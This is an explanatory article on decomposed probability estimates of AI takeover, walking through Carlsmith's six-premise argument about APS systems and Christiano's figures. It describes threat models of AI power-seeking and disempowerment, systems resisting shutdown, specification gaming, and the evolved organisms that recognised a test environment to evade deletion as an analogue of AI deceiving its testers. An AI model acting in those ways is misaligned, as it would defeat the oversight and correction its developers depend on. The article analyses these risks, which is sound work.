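# AI takeover probability estimates that specify which AI systems fail

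## What a decomposed takeover estimate is

A takeover estimate is the probability a person gives to artificial intelligence (AI) systems taking control of the world away from humanity. Some people judge the event as a whole and report a single number. Others make a decomposed estimate by splitting the event into parts, putting a probability on each part, and multiplying or adding these to get a total. The advantage is that the author has to write down which AI systems the number is about and where things go wrong, so a critic can dispute one step without disputing the rest.

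A single number is much harder to dispute or compare than a decomposed estimate. A list in Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) runs from 2%, for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, to above 90%, for Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger. Everybody on the list takes the risk seriously. The 50% listed for the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky is for "a somewhat related question", and the other estimates may not all be for the same question either.

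### Misalignment, takeover and catastrophe

Most ways an AI system can fail have nothing to do with takeover. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) describes a system that tries to make money on the stock market but loses it because it misjudged a share price. The designers did not intend the loss, but the system had the right objective and pursued it badly. Carlsmith calls unintended behaviour misaligned only when it comes from a problem with the system's objectives. He compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company, and failures like the trading loss to an employee giving a bad presentation.

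Misalignment alone is not enough for takeover. A system in charge of an electrical grid might, because of a fault in its objectives, send power to only one of two towns during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the harm stops there, and the system does not resist the engineers who come to fix it. Carlsmith is worried about power-seeking, which means active efforts by a system to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend. The grid system would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to improve its plans, or fought attempts to remove the grid from its control.

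An agent pursuing almost any objective will do better if it has more money and computing power and nobody can switch it off. So a capable planner with faulty objectives has a reason to seek power even if no one gave it power as a goal. This claim is called instrumental convergence. As a rudimentary example, Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them, but the players still learned to take control of the blocks and ramps, and the hiders learned to lock ramps away from the seekers. This is thin evidence about advanced systems, because the setting was very simple and the trainers were not trying to discourage the players from grabbing resources. Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical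 claim that could turn out false, for instance if ordinary training teaches systems not to consider plans for gaining power at all.

Takeover is the outcome in which AI systems that do not share human values govern the world. It can happen through many systems failing at the same time, rather than one rebelling. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes this in the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, set in a world that already relies on AI systems to run its warehouses, factories and data centres. He considers this the most likely scenario but not the only one. Carlsmith's nearest equivalent is disempowerment, in which nearly all humans permanently lose power to AI systems without having intended it.

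Extinction is simpler and means that no humans are left. Existential catastrophe is the hardest of these terms to define. Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in using it to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures that human civilisation could realistically reach. Hilary Greaves examines several rival definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, including one based on extinction and one based on lost potential. Carlsmith points out that if an existential catastrophe is any large drop in the expected value of the future, then merely learning that the universe is smaller than we thought could count as one.

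AI takeover, human extinction and existential catastrophe are different outcomes that overlap, so they have different probabilities. AI systems might take over and leave people alive. A war fought with AI-designed weapons might kill everyone without any AI system taking control. Humans might use AI to set up a permanent dictatorship, which would be an existential catastrophe without AI takeover or extinction. It is also at least conceivable that AI systems would take over and then bring about a good future, so that the takeover would not be an existential catastrophe.

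Paul Christiano's estimates differ widely depending on the outcome. According to *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, a forum post that reproduces and charts his figures, he gives 22% to takeover, 20% to most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, and 46% to humanity somehow irreversibly messing up its future in that period. A month earlier, Astral Codex Ten had listed his estimate as "10 - 20%". Most of the gap between that range and the 46% may come from a difference in the outcome being estimated, but a reader comparing the two would conclude that he had changed his mind dramatically.

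Confusion between extinction and loss of power also weakens arguments about AI risk. *Levels of Doom*, an online essay, describes a listener who expects humans to lose power but survive. The listener dismisses an argument that humans risk extinction, although parts of it would apply equally to the loss of power.

### Multiplying premises

The usual way to decompose an estimate is a premise chain: a series of claims, each with a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. A probability of that sort is a conditional probability. The notation P(B | A) stands for the probability of B given that A is true, and Carlsmith puts the same vertical bar after his premises to show what each one takes for granted. The rule for combining them is the chain rule:

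P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

In an invented example, premise A is that people can build a certain kind of AI system by some date, which has a 50% probability. Premise B is that some of these systems go into use and seek power in unintended ways, which has a 40% probability if A is true. Premise C is that this power-seeking ends in takeover, which has a 50% probability if A and B are both true. Out of a hundred possible futures, people can build the systems in fifty. Some systems seek power in twenty of those fifty, and they take control in ten of those twenty. The takeover estimate is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%.

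The conditions matter because leaving them out counts the same doubts several times. In this example, power-seeking happens in only twenty of the hundred futures and takeover in only ten, so the unconditional probabilities of B and C are 20% and 10%. Someone who multiplied 50%, 20% and 10% would get 1%, a tenth of the right answer. Few people would make the mistake this crudely, but a milder version is easy to make. To judge premise C properly, a forecaster has to imagine a world where dangerous systems are already loose and then ask what happens next. Carlsmith lists the difficulty of doing this among the biases that an argument with many steps can introduce.

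A reader can also remove a premise from the chain. Dividing the 10% by the 50% for premise A gives 20%, the chance of takeover if the systems can be built in time. This estimate given feasibility is often a better guide to how dangerous someone thinks the technology is, because doubts about the speed of AI progress don't lower it.

### Adding routes

Multiplying the probabilities in a chain of premises gives the probability of one route to disaster, the one in which every premise is true. If a premise is false, disaster may still come some other way. Carlsmith therefore describes his own result as a lower bound, even for catastrophes that involve power-seeking AI. For instance, systems outside his definition might also seek power, or people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive to do so. *Will AI end everything?*, a talk on how to make such guesses,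 works through one line of argument in numbers and similarly advises that an overall guess has to include other considerations.

To cover several routes to takeover, an estimator adds up their probabilities, which gives the right total only if no future is counted twice. In the earlier example, ten of the hundred futures end in takeover by the route through A, B and C. If a different route leads to takeover in a tenth of the remaining ninety, that adds nine more, for a total of 19%. Giving each route 10% and adding them would produce 20%, because one future in which both things go wrong would be counted twice. Christiano avoids this by defining his cases so that they can't overlap. He adds 15% for takeover by AI systems that humans build to 7% for the case where those systems do not take over but build smarter ones, and a takeover follows later.

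Each term in such a sum can itself be a product, so the two methods are compatible. But comparing one person's product with another person's sum can mislead, because an estimate for a single route should be lower than an estimate for all routes, even if the two people agree about everything.

### Systems, date and outcome

Anyone making a decomposed estimate, however they calculate it, has to specify which AI systems it covers, what counts as the disaster, and the date by which the disaster would have to occur.

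An estimate's system class is the kind of AI system it covers. Carlsmith uses his own class, APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems, while Christiano's figures refer to powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete. A wide class includes weaker systems, so people will probably be able to build something in it sooner, but the average member will be less dangerous. Carlsmith says he deliberately leaned towards a wide class, and he warns readers to remember this when they assign probabilities.

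Widening the class of AI systems can change the component probabilities in a takeover estimate without changing their product. Suppose that only very strong systems could take over, and that they have a 40% chance of existing by some date and a 25% chance of taking over if they do. The product is 10%. A second forecaster agrees with all of this but writes the estimate about a wider class, which has an 80% chance of existing by then. Because the danger still comes only from the very strong systems, this forecaster must put the chance of takeover, given that the wider class exists, at 12.5%, and the product is again 10%. Someone who compared only the 25% with the 12.5% would wrongly conclude that the first forecaster was twice as worried as the second.

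The choice of date, by contrast, does change the total. Carlsmith set his deadline at 2070 to remind himself and his readers that many of them should live to see the outcome, and he notes that a later date would raise his numbers. An author can also count from when the systems arrive, as Christiano does with his ten-year figures, which leaves the speed of AI progress out of the calculation.

Three invented forecasters illustrate the effect of a deadline. Each puts the chance of takeover at 20% if the relevant systems exist and, for simplicity, expects any takeover to happen soon after those systems exist. A person's headline estimate is the final probability they report.

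| Forecaster | Deadline | Chance the systems exist by then | Chance of takeover if they do | Headline estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2050 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Ben | 2100 | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Clara | 2050 | 25% | 20% | 5% |

Anna and Ben agree about everything, and if Anna extended her deadline to 2100, she would report 16%, as Ben does. Clara disagrees with them about how fast AI will progress. Everyone in the table considers the systems equally dangerous, yet the highest headline estimate is more than three times the lowest.

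The outcome being estimated determines where the chain of premises ends. One of Carlsmith's premises concerns power-seeking that does more than a trillion dollars of damage, the next concerns permanent disempowerment, and the last is that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. A forecaster who stopped at the trillion-dollar premise would report a higher probability than one who continued to the last. The choice of outcome also explains an apparent contradiction between the two main estimates. Carlsmith considers existential catastrophe less likely than disempowerment because it requires one more premise to hold, while Christiano considers irreversible failure more likely than takeover because it includes other ways of ruining the future.

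### The estimates and their spread

Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and published it in April 2021 and as a preprint in 2022. He multiplied the probabilities of six premises and got about 5% for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review the report and give their own probabilities, and it published the answers of those who consented. Their estimates run from 0.00002% to above 77%. Open Philanthropy chose some reviewers because it expected their estimates to be higher or lower than Carlsmith's, so the range is weak evidence of how common each view is. A separate group of 21 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, later answered much the same questions.

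Christiano published his figures in a short post in April 2023 to clear up confusion about what he believed. He gave separate probabilities for takeover, mass death and a ruined future, and split the takeover probability by whether humans or earlier AI systems had built the AI responsible.

Estimates may differ because they cover different systems, dates and outcomes, or because people disagree about the danger. Carlsmith and Christiano differ on all three choices, so their totals cannot be compared directly. Those choices should explain very little of the spread among Carlsmith's reviewers, who all had the same deadline and the same six premises. But Carlsmith concedes that his wording is loose enough that people who disagree about a premise may be interpreting it differently, and his description of which systems he means is the phrase most open to interpretation.

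## The systems Carlsmith's estimate is about

Carlsmith's estimate is about AI systems that combine advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Carlsmith defines these properties loosely and invites readers who want sharper definitions to supply their own, because he thinks his discussion doesn't depend heavily on the details. This looseness is reasonable in an argument about why AI systems might seek power, but less so in a probability estimate, because the boundary of the class determines which futures count towards the first premise and which systems a reader should picture when judging the other premises.

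### Advanced capability

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, in today's world, give real power to whoever does them very well. Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and strategy in business, war or politics. A system doesn't have to excel at all of these, so one that beat every human hacker but couldn't run a company or design a bridge could still qualify.

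The comparison is also with individual humans. Carlsmith points out that a system could far outperform the best individual workers and still lose to the best human organisations, which would have the best technology available, including AI systems that behave as intended. Many smaller systems working together can count as one system, as long as they automate the tasks almost completely between them. He wants the class to cover systems whose power-seeking would be worth taking seriously "in aggregate", so no member has to be a threat by itself.

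Carlsmith admits that this standard is imprecise, because the tasks that bring power change as technology and society change. A hacker that could break into anything in 2021 might fail against the defences of 2050. A system can also have an advanced capability without using it to gain power. Carlsmith imagines a brilliant hacker who writes badly and tries to become powerful through journalism. An AI system like that would meet the standard without being very threatening.

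### Agentic planning

A system engages in agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. Carlsmith's standard example is a person who works out how to get from New York to San Francisco and then makes the trip. She has a model of which actions lead to which results, and she picks actions whose results rate highly by her criteria.

Carlsmith doesn't try to settle the dispute over whether human minds really work like this. He requires only that a system fit the description closely enough that an observer can use the description to predict its behaviour. For example, anyone who knows that the traveller wants to be in San Francisco on Friday can predict that she will buy a ticket, whatever her neurons are doing.

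Under his definition, a planning system needn't contain an explicit formula for its objective or maximise expected utility, which means choosing the option with the best average result, weighting each outcome by its probability. It doesn't have to plan all the time or be able to modify itself. Its objectives can be short-term, complicated and different from one situation to the next. It may have no objectives until somebody gives it a task, and a system that can only answer questions may still qualify. It may be hard to tell whether a given system is planning, so the class could include systems that nobody recognises as planners.

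With these allowances, some modest systems count as agentic planners. They include MuZero, which learns a model of a game such as chess or Go and uses it to plan its moves, the earlier Go-playing system AlphaGo and, as far as Carlsmith understood them, various self-driving cars. A thermostat doesn't count. People say loosely that it is "trying" to keep a room warm, but they are less tempted to say that it is planning to, which is partly why Carlsmith emphasises planning over agency in general. A forest fire meets many proposed definitions of an agent because it brings about the same kind of result fairly reliably, but it doesn't meet this one because it doesn't use a model of the world to choose what to burn.

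Carlsmith leaves other cases open. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, carries out complex strategies over long stretches of play, but he doesn't know whether it represents the long-term consequences of its moves in anything like the required way. He is just as unsure about language models like GPT-3, which OpenAI trained to predict text. Such a model might plan internally while producing its output, and the output alone may not reveal it. Even a good plan in the output is poor evidence of internal planning. If a user types "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan:" and the model continues the text, it has generated a plan without using one to choose what to write.

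Carlsmith's later essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* turns this distinction into two conditions, being able to plan and behaving in a particular case as a result of planning. A language model could meet only the first if it can produce effective plans but doesn't choose its words by predicting their effects. People can also plan but sometimes act without planning, as when they pull a hand off a hot stove.

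The test is harder to apply to a group of systems. Carlsmith describes a company that automates its chief executive's strategic planning with several specialised programs. One generates plans, another predicts each plan's effect on long-term earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would consider the plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into smaller jobs. No single program has the goal of raising the company's earnings, but together they form an agentic planner. Carlsmith treats the whole arrangement as the system, and in a 2025 essay he again applies his discussion to the whole agent when its parts are modular.

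The company in this example built its planner deliberately. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), a position paper from IBM Research, argues that advanced capabilities can also emerge when fairly simple agents interact with one another and their environment, and that developers underestimate the risks because they focus on individual models. The paper draws its mechanisms from existing literature, so it is better evidence that this could happen than of how often it will. If it is right, a forecaster who inspects programs one at a time will miss some of the systems in Carlsmith's class. A future of narrow, specialised AI tools falls outside that class only if the tools don't form a planner when they work together.

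### Strategic awareness

A planner is strategically aware if the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the physical world. As a rough guide, Carlsmith suggests that it should be able to answer certain questions about as well as a human could, such as what would happen if it had access to more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning it off. Strategic awareness comes in degrees, and he sets no exact cut-off.

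AlphaGo fails because its models cover only the Go board. More computing power might help it win, and switching it off would stop it from winning, but it can't represent either event. MuZero fails for the same reason. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars fail too, because they combine a crude map of routes with short-term predictions about traffic, though he says he hasn't investigated them. A system like GPT-3 might have learned a great deal about computers, money and politics from its training text, but it would still fail unless it used that knowledge to make plans. These judgments apply to the systems of 2021, not their successors.

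In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) reviews the evidence for essentially the same argument as Carlsmith's, but about a different class of systems. She replaces strategic awareness with situational awareness, a more common term in AI safety that is easily confused with it. She defines situational awareness as a system's awareness that it is an AI system and of whether it is in training or in use. A system could have this without strategic awareness if it knew that its developers were testing it but had little idea what it could do with a large bank account. Hadshar's capable systems perform many important tasks at or above human level, whereas Carlsmith's must beat the best humans, but only at some tasks. Her goal-directed systems pursue goals consistently over long periods, whereas Carlsmith's agentic planners may drop an objective as soon as a job is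 done.

### Why he chose these properties

Carlsmith needs a class of systems to which instrumental convergence could apply. Power helps with almost any objective, but this affects a system's behaviour only if it chooses actions for their results (agentic planning) and can recognise what power would do for it (strategic awareness). A system that couldn't plan might know everything about how people acquire power and never act on it, while one without strategic awareness would be like AlphaGo, which plans but can't recognise what power would do for it. Carlsmith includes advanced capability for a different reason. A weak system could meet the other conditions and start seeking power, but its engineers would probably shut it down before it did much damage.

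Carlsmith thinks the case for expecting catastrophes from AI is strongest when it rests on something like planning in pursuit of objectives. It would be simpler to talk directly about AI systems that cause catastrophes, but he argues that this leaves out any reason to expect them. He also says that confusion about agency and objectives is one of the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead.

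The properties make power-seeking possible without guaranteeing it. Carlsmith observes that few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. The difference is how much effort it takes to get the money. An AI system's behaviour would similarly depend on its objectives and opportunities as well as its ability to plan.

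*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* describes what else a system needs in order to attempt a takeover rationally. It has to stick to its plans long enough to complete them, and takeover has to be among the plans it considers. It has to care about some outcome in the world over a long enough period for power to be useful. An assistant that must fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that would take longer than that. The attempt also has to look better to the system than its best peaceful option, given the chance of failure and anything it would dislike doing along the way. An APS system can lack any of these features, and a system that plans one short task at a time will probably lack several.

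### Stronger and different thresholds

Carlsmith avoids the milestones that many other forecasts of AI progress use, such as "human-level AI," which has several meanings. It can refer to a single system that is in some general sense as intelligent as a person, or to one that can do whatever a given person can do, which leaves open whether that person is average or the best in the world. It can also refer to a level of automation at which unaided machines do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. Carlsmith prefers this last version and would choose it if he wanted a more precise threshold, but he doesn't use it because he thinks AI could become dangerous earlier.

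Superintelligence is a more demanding standard than APS. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest, whereas an APS system may outperform humans in only some domains and by a small margin. "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) is looser than either term. Some writers use it for a human-like ability to learn, and others for a level of performance. Carlsmith complains that it sometimes means little more than "the big AI thing". He also passes over "transformative AI", which Open Philanthropy defines by its effects, as AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI systems that disempowered humanity would certainly count as transformative, but a forecaster estimating the chance of that outcome can't also use it to define the cause.

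A survey that Carlsmith cites shows that forecasts depend heavily on the choice of milestone. Depending on the form of the question, AI experts gave a median probability of more than 30% or more than 50% that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066. The experts surveyed gave only 3% or 10% to the full automation of labour by that year, although the two milestones sound almost identical. Carlsmith calls the experts' views notably inconsistent and advises against giving the numbers much weight.

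*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an online essay, proposes a narrower class called strategically superhuman agents. A system that surpassed every human at chemistry but was mediocre at strategy could be an APS system without being a strategically superhuman agent. Because the criterion is strategic power, many weaknesses don't matter; an AI system that is clumsy with a Rubik's Cube can pay or persuade a human to solve it. AI built to do the work of chief executives, generals and presidents is a particular concern in the essay. Carlsmith's 2025 essay also concentrates on a stronger kind of system, the superintelligent agent that meets his longer list of conditions.

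Some of these thresholds, though demanding, could be met without APS systems. Machines could in principle take over all human work without including any strategically aware planners, since tasks such as translation and classifying proteins don't seem to need them. Superintelligent APS systems, by contrast, are a subset of APS systems, so if people can build them, they can build APS systems.

### "Necessary" rather than "sufficient"

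An ideal capability threshold would include every system that could contribute to a takeover and no others. Carlsmith says he has never heard of a threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubts that one exists. A threshold high enough to guarantee danger would leave out somewhat weaker systems that could be dangerous in large numbers or in a badly prepared world. Carlsmith preferred to err towards "necessary", so his class includes systems that might not be very threatening alone or even together.

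Even misaligned power-seeking by an APS system may be minor. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, in which a robot police officer pins down the wrong person but otherwise keeps obeying human instructions. The word "necessary" is only approximate, because Carlsmith accepts that systems outside the class could also seek power.

### One forecast, two classes

Widening the class can change the parts of an estimate without changing its total, as in the earlier example of two forecasters who both arrived at 10%. A more detailed invented forecast shows which parts change and when the totals differ too. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that people will be able to build a weak class of AI system by the deadline. If they can, there is a 50% chance that they will also be able to build a strong class, which is a subset of the weak one. If they can build the strong class,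 there is a 20% chance of catastrophe. For now, suppose that catastrophe can't happen any other way.

Of 1,000 possible futures, 900 contain the weak class, 450 of those also contain the strong class, and 90 end in catastrophe. Catastrophe therefore occurs in 10% of the futures that contain the weak class and 20% of those that contain the strong class.

| Class named in the estimate | Chance that people can build it | Chance of catastrophe if they can | Overall chance of catastrophe |
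|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Strong | 45% | 20% | 9% |

With W for the weak class, S for the strong class and D for catastrophe, the calculation is:

P(D) = P(W) × P(S | W) × P(D | S) = 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09

The choice of class only determines where the middle factor goes. An estimate for the strong class includes it in the chance that people can build the systems (0.9 × 0.5), and an estimate for the weak class includes it in the danger (0.5 × 0.2). In Carlsmith's argument, choosing the weak class would spread the reduction in danger over the later premises. Weak systems may be easier to control, for example, and the harm they do is less likely to grow until it disempowers humanity.

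The totals match only if both estimates count every route to catastrophe. Suppose the weak systems are somewhat dangerous too, and catastrophe follows in 4% of the 450 futures where people can build only those. That adds 18 futures and raises the total to 108, or 10.8%. An estimate for the weak class already includes those 18. A premise chain about the strong class still gives 9%, so the missing 1.8% has to be added as a separate route. Carlsmith's wide class has the advantage of leaving less danger outside the chain.

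The forecaster also has to keep the same class of systems in mind throughout. Someone might use the written definition when judging the first premise and give it 90%, then imagine a superintelligence when judging the danger and give that 20%. The product is 18%, twice the correct 9%. The opposite mistake, combining 45% with 10%, gives 4.5%. So a forecaster whose opinions never change could report totals that differ by a factor of four just by switching between classes, and a loosely worded definition makes switching easier. Some of Carlsmith's reviewers objected to his definition of the class.

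If a forecaster's probabilities obey the rules of probability, the choice of class therefore changes the estimate given feasibility (10% or 20% in the original example) but not the overall figure, once every route is included. Converting one estimate given feasibility into the other requires the forecaster's probability that the strong class will be feasible by the deadline if the weak class is. A person asked only about the weak class has no reason to state that probability.

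## How six premises produce five percent

Carlsmith's argument has six premises, all with a deadline of 2070. The first three are that people will be able to build APS systems, will have strong incentives to do so, and will find well-behaved ones much harder to build than misbehaving ones that still look worth using. The other three are that some of the systems in use will seek power and do enormous damage, that this power-seeking will grow until it disempowers humanity, and that the disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. In April 2021 Carlsmith gave each premise a conditional probability. He called the numbers unstable and said readers should hold them lightly, but he thought they would make disagreement more productive than a phrase like "significant risk".

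### Timelines: 65%

The first premise is that building APS systems will become possible and financially feasible by 2070. It does not depend on the other premises, and it can be true even if nobody builds such a system.

Carlsmith spends little time on whether APS systems can be built by 2070, and relies mostly on his own judgment and research by his colleagues at Open Philanthropy. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, had built a model that starts from the human brain and extrapolates trends in machine learning. It gave a probability above 65% that someone would develop transformative AI by 2070. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median forecast for the first publicly known AGI, by the site's own definition, was 2038. Neither forecast is about APS systems, so Carlsmith still had to judge how much easier or harder those would be to build.

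He could imagine going somewhat below 65%, but a figure under about 10% seemed "weirdly confident" to him. He also rejected the idea that such difficult forecasts should default to a very low probability.

### Incentives: 80%

The next premise is that if people can build APS systems, they will have strong incentives to do so. Carlsmith uses "incentives" in an unusually broad sense. In his example, people pay well for tables, and the cheapest way to make a table is out of flammable wood. He would say that there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if every customer would be just as happy with a fire-resistant one. Similarly, there can be incentives to build APS systems when nobody particularly wants a machine that plans, as long as no other design does the job as well or as cheaply.

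He believes the premise mainly because planning and strategic awareness are useful. Running a company or a research programme means choosing actions for their results, often with few chances to learn by trial and error, which is hard without understanding the people and institutions involved. Training methods might also favour APS systems. Many jobs have too little data to train a system directly, so the most efficient way to automate them might be to train a general agent with a broad understanding of the world and then adapt it to each job. Planning could even develop by accident in a system trained only to predict text.

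The remaining 20% comes mostly from doubts about usefulness. Carlsmith thinks people have a poor record when they argue that machines will need an ability because humans use it for the same task. Self-driving cars in 2021, for example, had little of the broad understanding of their surroundings that someone might have expected them to need. Perhaps collections of specialised programs, or neural networks that don't plan, will be good enough at everything else too. Developers might also avoid APS systems because they are dangerous, or because such systems might deserve moral concern.

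This premise determines how much the choice of system class matters in the later ones. Carlsmith words it in terms of incentives but treats it as a question about what kind of AI the economy will rely on. If it is false, he says, systems outside the class are "basically the only game in town". The later premises are all about APS systems, so they depend on this one. A forecaster who expects specialised tools to do most of the work should lower the probability of this premise, but not lower the later ones for the same reason.

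The class can still include specialised systems, such as a strategically aware planner that is good at only one kind of scientific research. Carlsmith thinks such a system would probably be easier to control than a general one, so its narrowness is a reason to lower the probabilities of the later premises rather than this one.

### Alignment difficulty: 40%

The third premise is that, if APS systems are feasible and people have strong incentives to build them, practically PS-aligned systems will be much harder to develop than practically PS-misaligned ones that are "at least superficially attractive to deploy". PS stands for power-seeking. A system is practically PS-aligned if it would not seek power in unintended ways on any input it would actually receive if deployed, and practically PS-misaligned if it would do so on at least some of those inputs.

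Practical PS-alignment is easier to achieve than full PS-alignment. Carlsmith calls a system fully PS-aligned only if no physically possible input would lead it to seek power in unintended ways, and he expects that to be very difficult. A practically aligned system can have dangerous tendencies as long as nothing it encounters sets them off. Developers can therefore succeed by restricting a system's abilities or surroundings, even if its objectives are faulty. Carlsmith compares this to hiring a contractor who only wants money for himself. The arrangement works because he has no access to the company's bank account and would get into trouble for stealing.

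The premise requires misaligned systems to be attractive to deploy as well as easy to build, which excludes obvious failures. If designers can't stop house-cleaning robots from killing cats, probably nobody will be able to sell the robots, so few cats will die. The premise could be false because alignment turns out to be manageable, or because testing exposes the misaligned systems before anybody wants to use them.

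Carlsmith has several reasons to expect alignment to be hard. Developers usually can't specify a machine-learning system's objectives directly, so they reward behaviour that seems to reflect the right ones. In one experiment, a system rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat race course learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Even a perfect measure of success may not be enough. If a green arrow marks the exit of every maze in training, a system may learn to look for green arrows, and it will go to the wrong place when the arrow is somewhere else.

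Testing may miss such problems if a system behaves differently during tests. Carlsmith cites an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to limit how fast his simulated organisms reproduced. Ofria measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there, which let them survive and keep reproducing outside it. Carlsmith calls this a rudimentary form of the behaviour. The experiment shows that selection can defeat a test, but it is weak evidence that an advanced AI system would deceive its developers on purpose.

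He also sees reasons for optimism. Developers will penalise any power-seeking they notice during training, which may help a lot, and they have decades to improve their methods. They could also build systems with short-term objectives, which give less reason to seek power. Deception also requires a system to care about being deployed, expect to gain enough from it, and avoid detection by people looking for deception.

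People may want to use a dangerous AI system even if it hasn't deceived them. Carlsmith imagines chimpanzees bred to be cleverer than humans, which will design vaccines or plan election campaigns in return for food and entertainment. Many people would want to use them, even knowing that the chimpanzees might seize power if they got the chance. Useful AI systems could be just as tempting, especially to anyone who feared that a competitor would use them first.

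The AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah, summarising the report in the Alignment Newsletter (2021), lists the remedies Carlsmith considers and says Carlsmith argues that they all seem quite hard. This is a fair description of the discussion, but it could mislead readers about Carlsmith's estimate. He gave the premise a 40% probability, so he thought it was more likely to be false than true. He was much more confident that full alignment would be difficult than that practically aligned systems would be much harder to build than tempting misaligned ones.

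### High-impact failures: 65%

Under the first three premises, tempting but misaligned APS systems are much easier to build than aligned ones, but nobody has necessarily deployed them. The fourth premise is that some deployed APS systems will encounter inputs that lead them to seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars.

That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and somewhat more than Carlsmith's figure of $770 billion for the Chernobyl disaster, but far below one estimate of Covid-19's cost to the United States, $16 trillion. Only damage from power-seeking by APS systems counts, but the total can come from many systems that each do much less. The figure is a minimum, so a sudden takeover with no smaller disaster before it would satisfy both this premise and the next.

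Carlsmith raises his probability to 65% here because the earlier premises describe a dangerous situation. People are probably building systems that would seek power if deployed, and at least some of those people want to deploy them. Over time, more companies and governments will be able to deploy them, including some that are careless or badly informed. Each will suffer only part of the harm from a disaster, and the careful ones will feel pressure to keep up with the rest. Carlsmith is pessimistic about international coordination to prevent this, and he points to the world's slow response to climate change.

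On the other hand, he expects a good number of warning shots, harmful but containable failures, before anything on this scale happens. The premise is true only if people fail to respond to them adequately. The misaligned systems might also have limited abilities or short-term objectives, which would limit the damage. And companies have strong reasons to avoid such failures even if they care only about money. Boeing's 737 MAX crashes, for example, cost it about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

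Warning shots might help less than they seem to. If developers punish a system whenever they catch it lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would catch. More capable systems will also be better at predicting which attempts to gain power would fail, so warning shots could become rarer while the problem remained, and people might then conclude that they had solved it.

### Disempowerment: 40%

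The fifth premise is that, if APS systems have done more than $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, some of this power-seeking will grow, "in aggregate", until nearly all humans have permanently lost power.

Carlsmith's argument doesn't require a single AI system to take over the world. He again uses chimpanzees as a comparison. They have very little power relative to humans, even though humans compete with one another and no one person or institution rules the world. Humans could end up in a similar position among many competing AI systems. Carlsmith also doesn't assume that AI capabilities will improve suddenly, although he thinks this would be more dangerous because it would leave less time to react.

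The main reason for doubt is that a trillion dollars of damage falls far short of permanently disempowering humanity. A system may seek power and fail to get it. It might need computing power, money, factories or human help, some of which would take time to acquire and be hard to hide. People could also use other AI systems to strengthen their defences. Serious failures would also provoke a reaction. Governments might ban certain systems or sign treaties that were politically impossible before, much as accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States.

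But people might correct each failure without fixing its cause. If aligned systems are more expensive or less capable, anyone who insists on using them will be at a disadvantage, including people trying to defend against the misaligned ones. Some systems might behave well for years after deployment and seek power only once other failures had weakened human institutions. Carlsmith says things would be "looking dire" by this stage, but he thinks it more likely than not that humanity would avoid permanent disempowerment.

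### Existential catastrophe: 95%

The last premise is that permanent disempowerment, if it happened, would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith says he hasn't thought about this premise very much.

The sixth premise, that human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, would be false if the AI systems that took over went on to create a good enough future. Some people expect this because they think all sufficiently intelligent minds will come to want similar things, perhaps because those things are objectively right. Carlsmith finds that reason unconvincing. He argues that if somebody programs an AI system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't cause it to see that it should try to win, or reduce poverty instead. He finds other reasons for optimism harder to assess, such as the possibility that the systems would cooperate with weaker agents for strategic reasons,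 or that they would be conscious and enjoy their lives.

Carlsmith's premise is about humans losing power without having chosen to. He doesn't claim that humans have a right to rule over AI systems forever, and he thinks sharing power with them may eventually be the right choice, especially if they are conscious and cooperative.

### Multiplying the premises

Carlsmith's estimate is the product of these six probabilities:

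0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

For 1,000 hypothetical futures, the last column of this table gives the number in which every premise up to that row is true.

| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Futures remaining out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 650 |
| Incentives | 80% | 520 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 208 |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 135 |
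| Disempowerment | 40% | 54 |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 51 |

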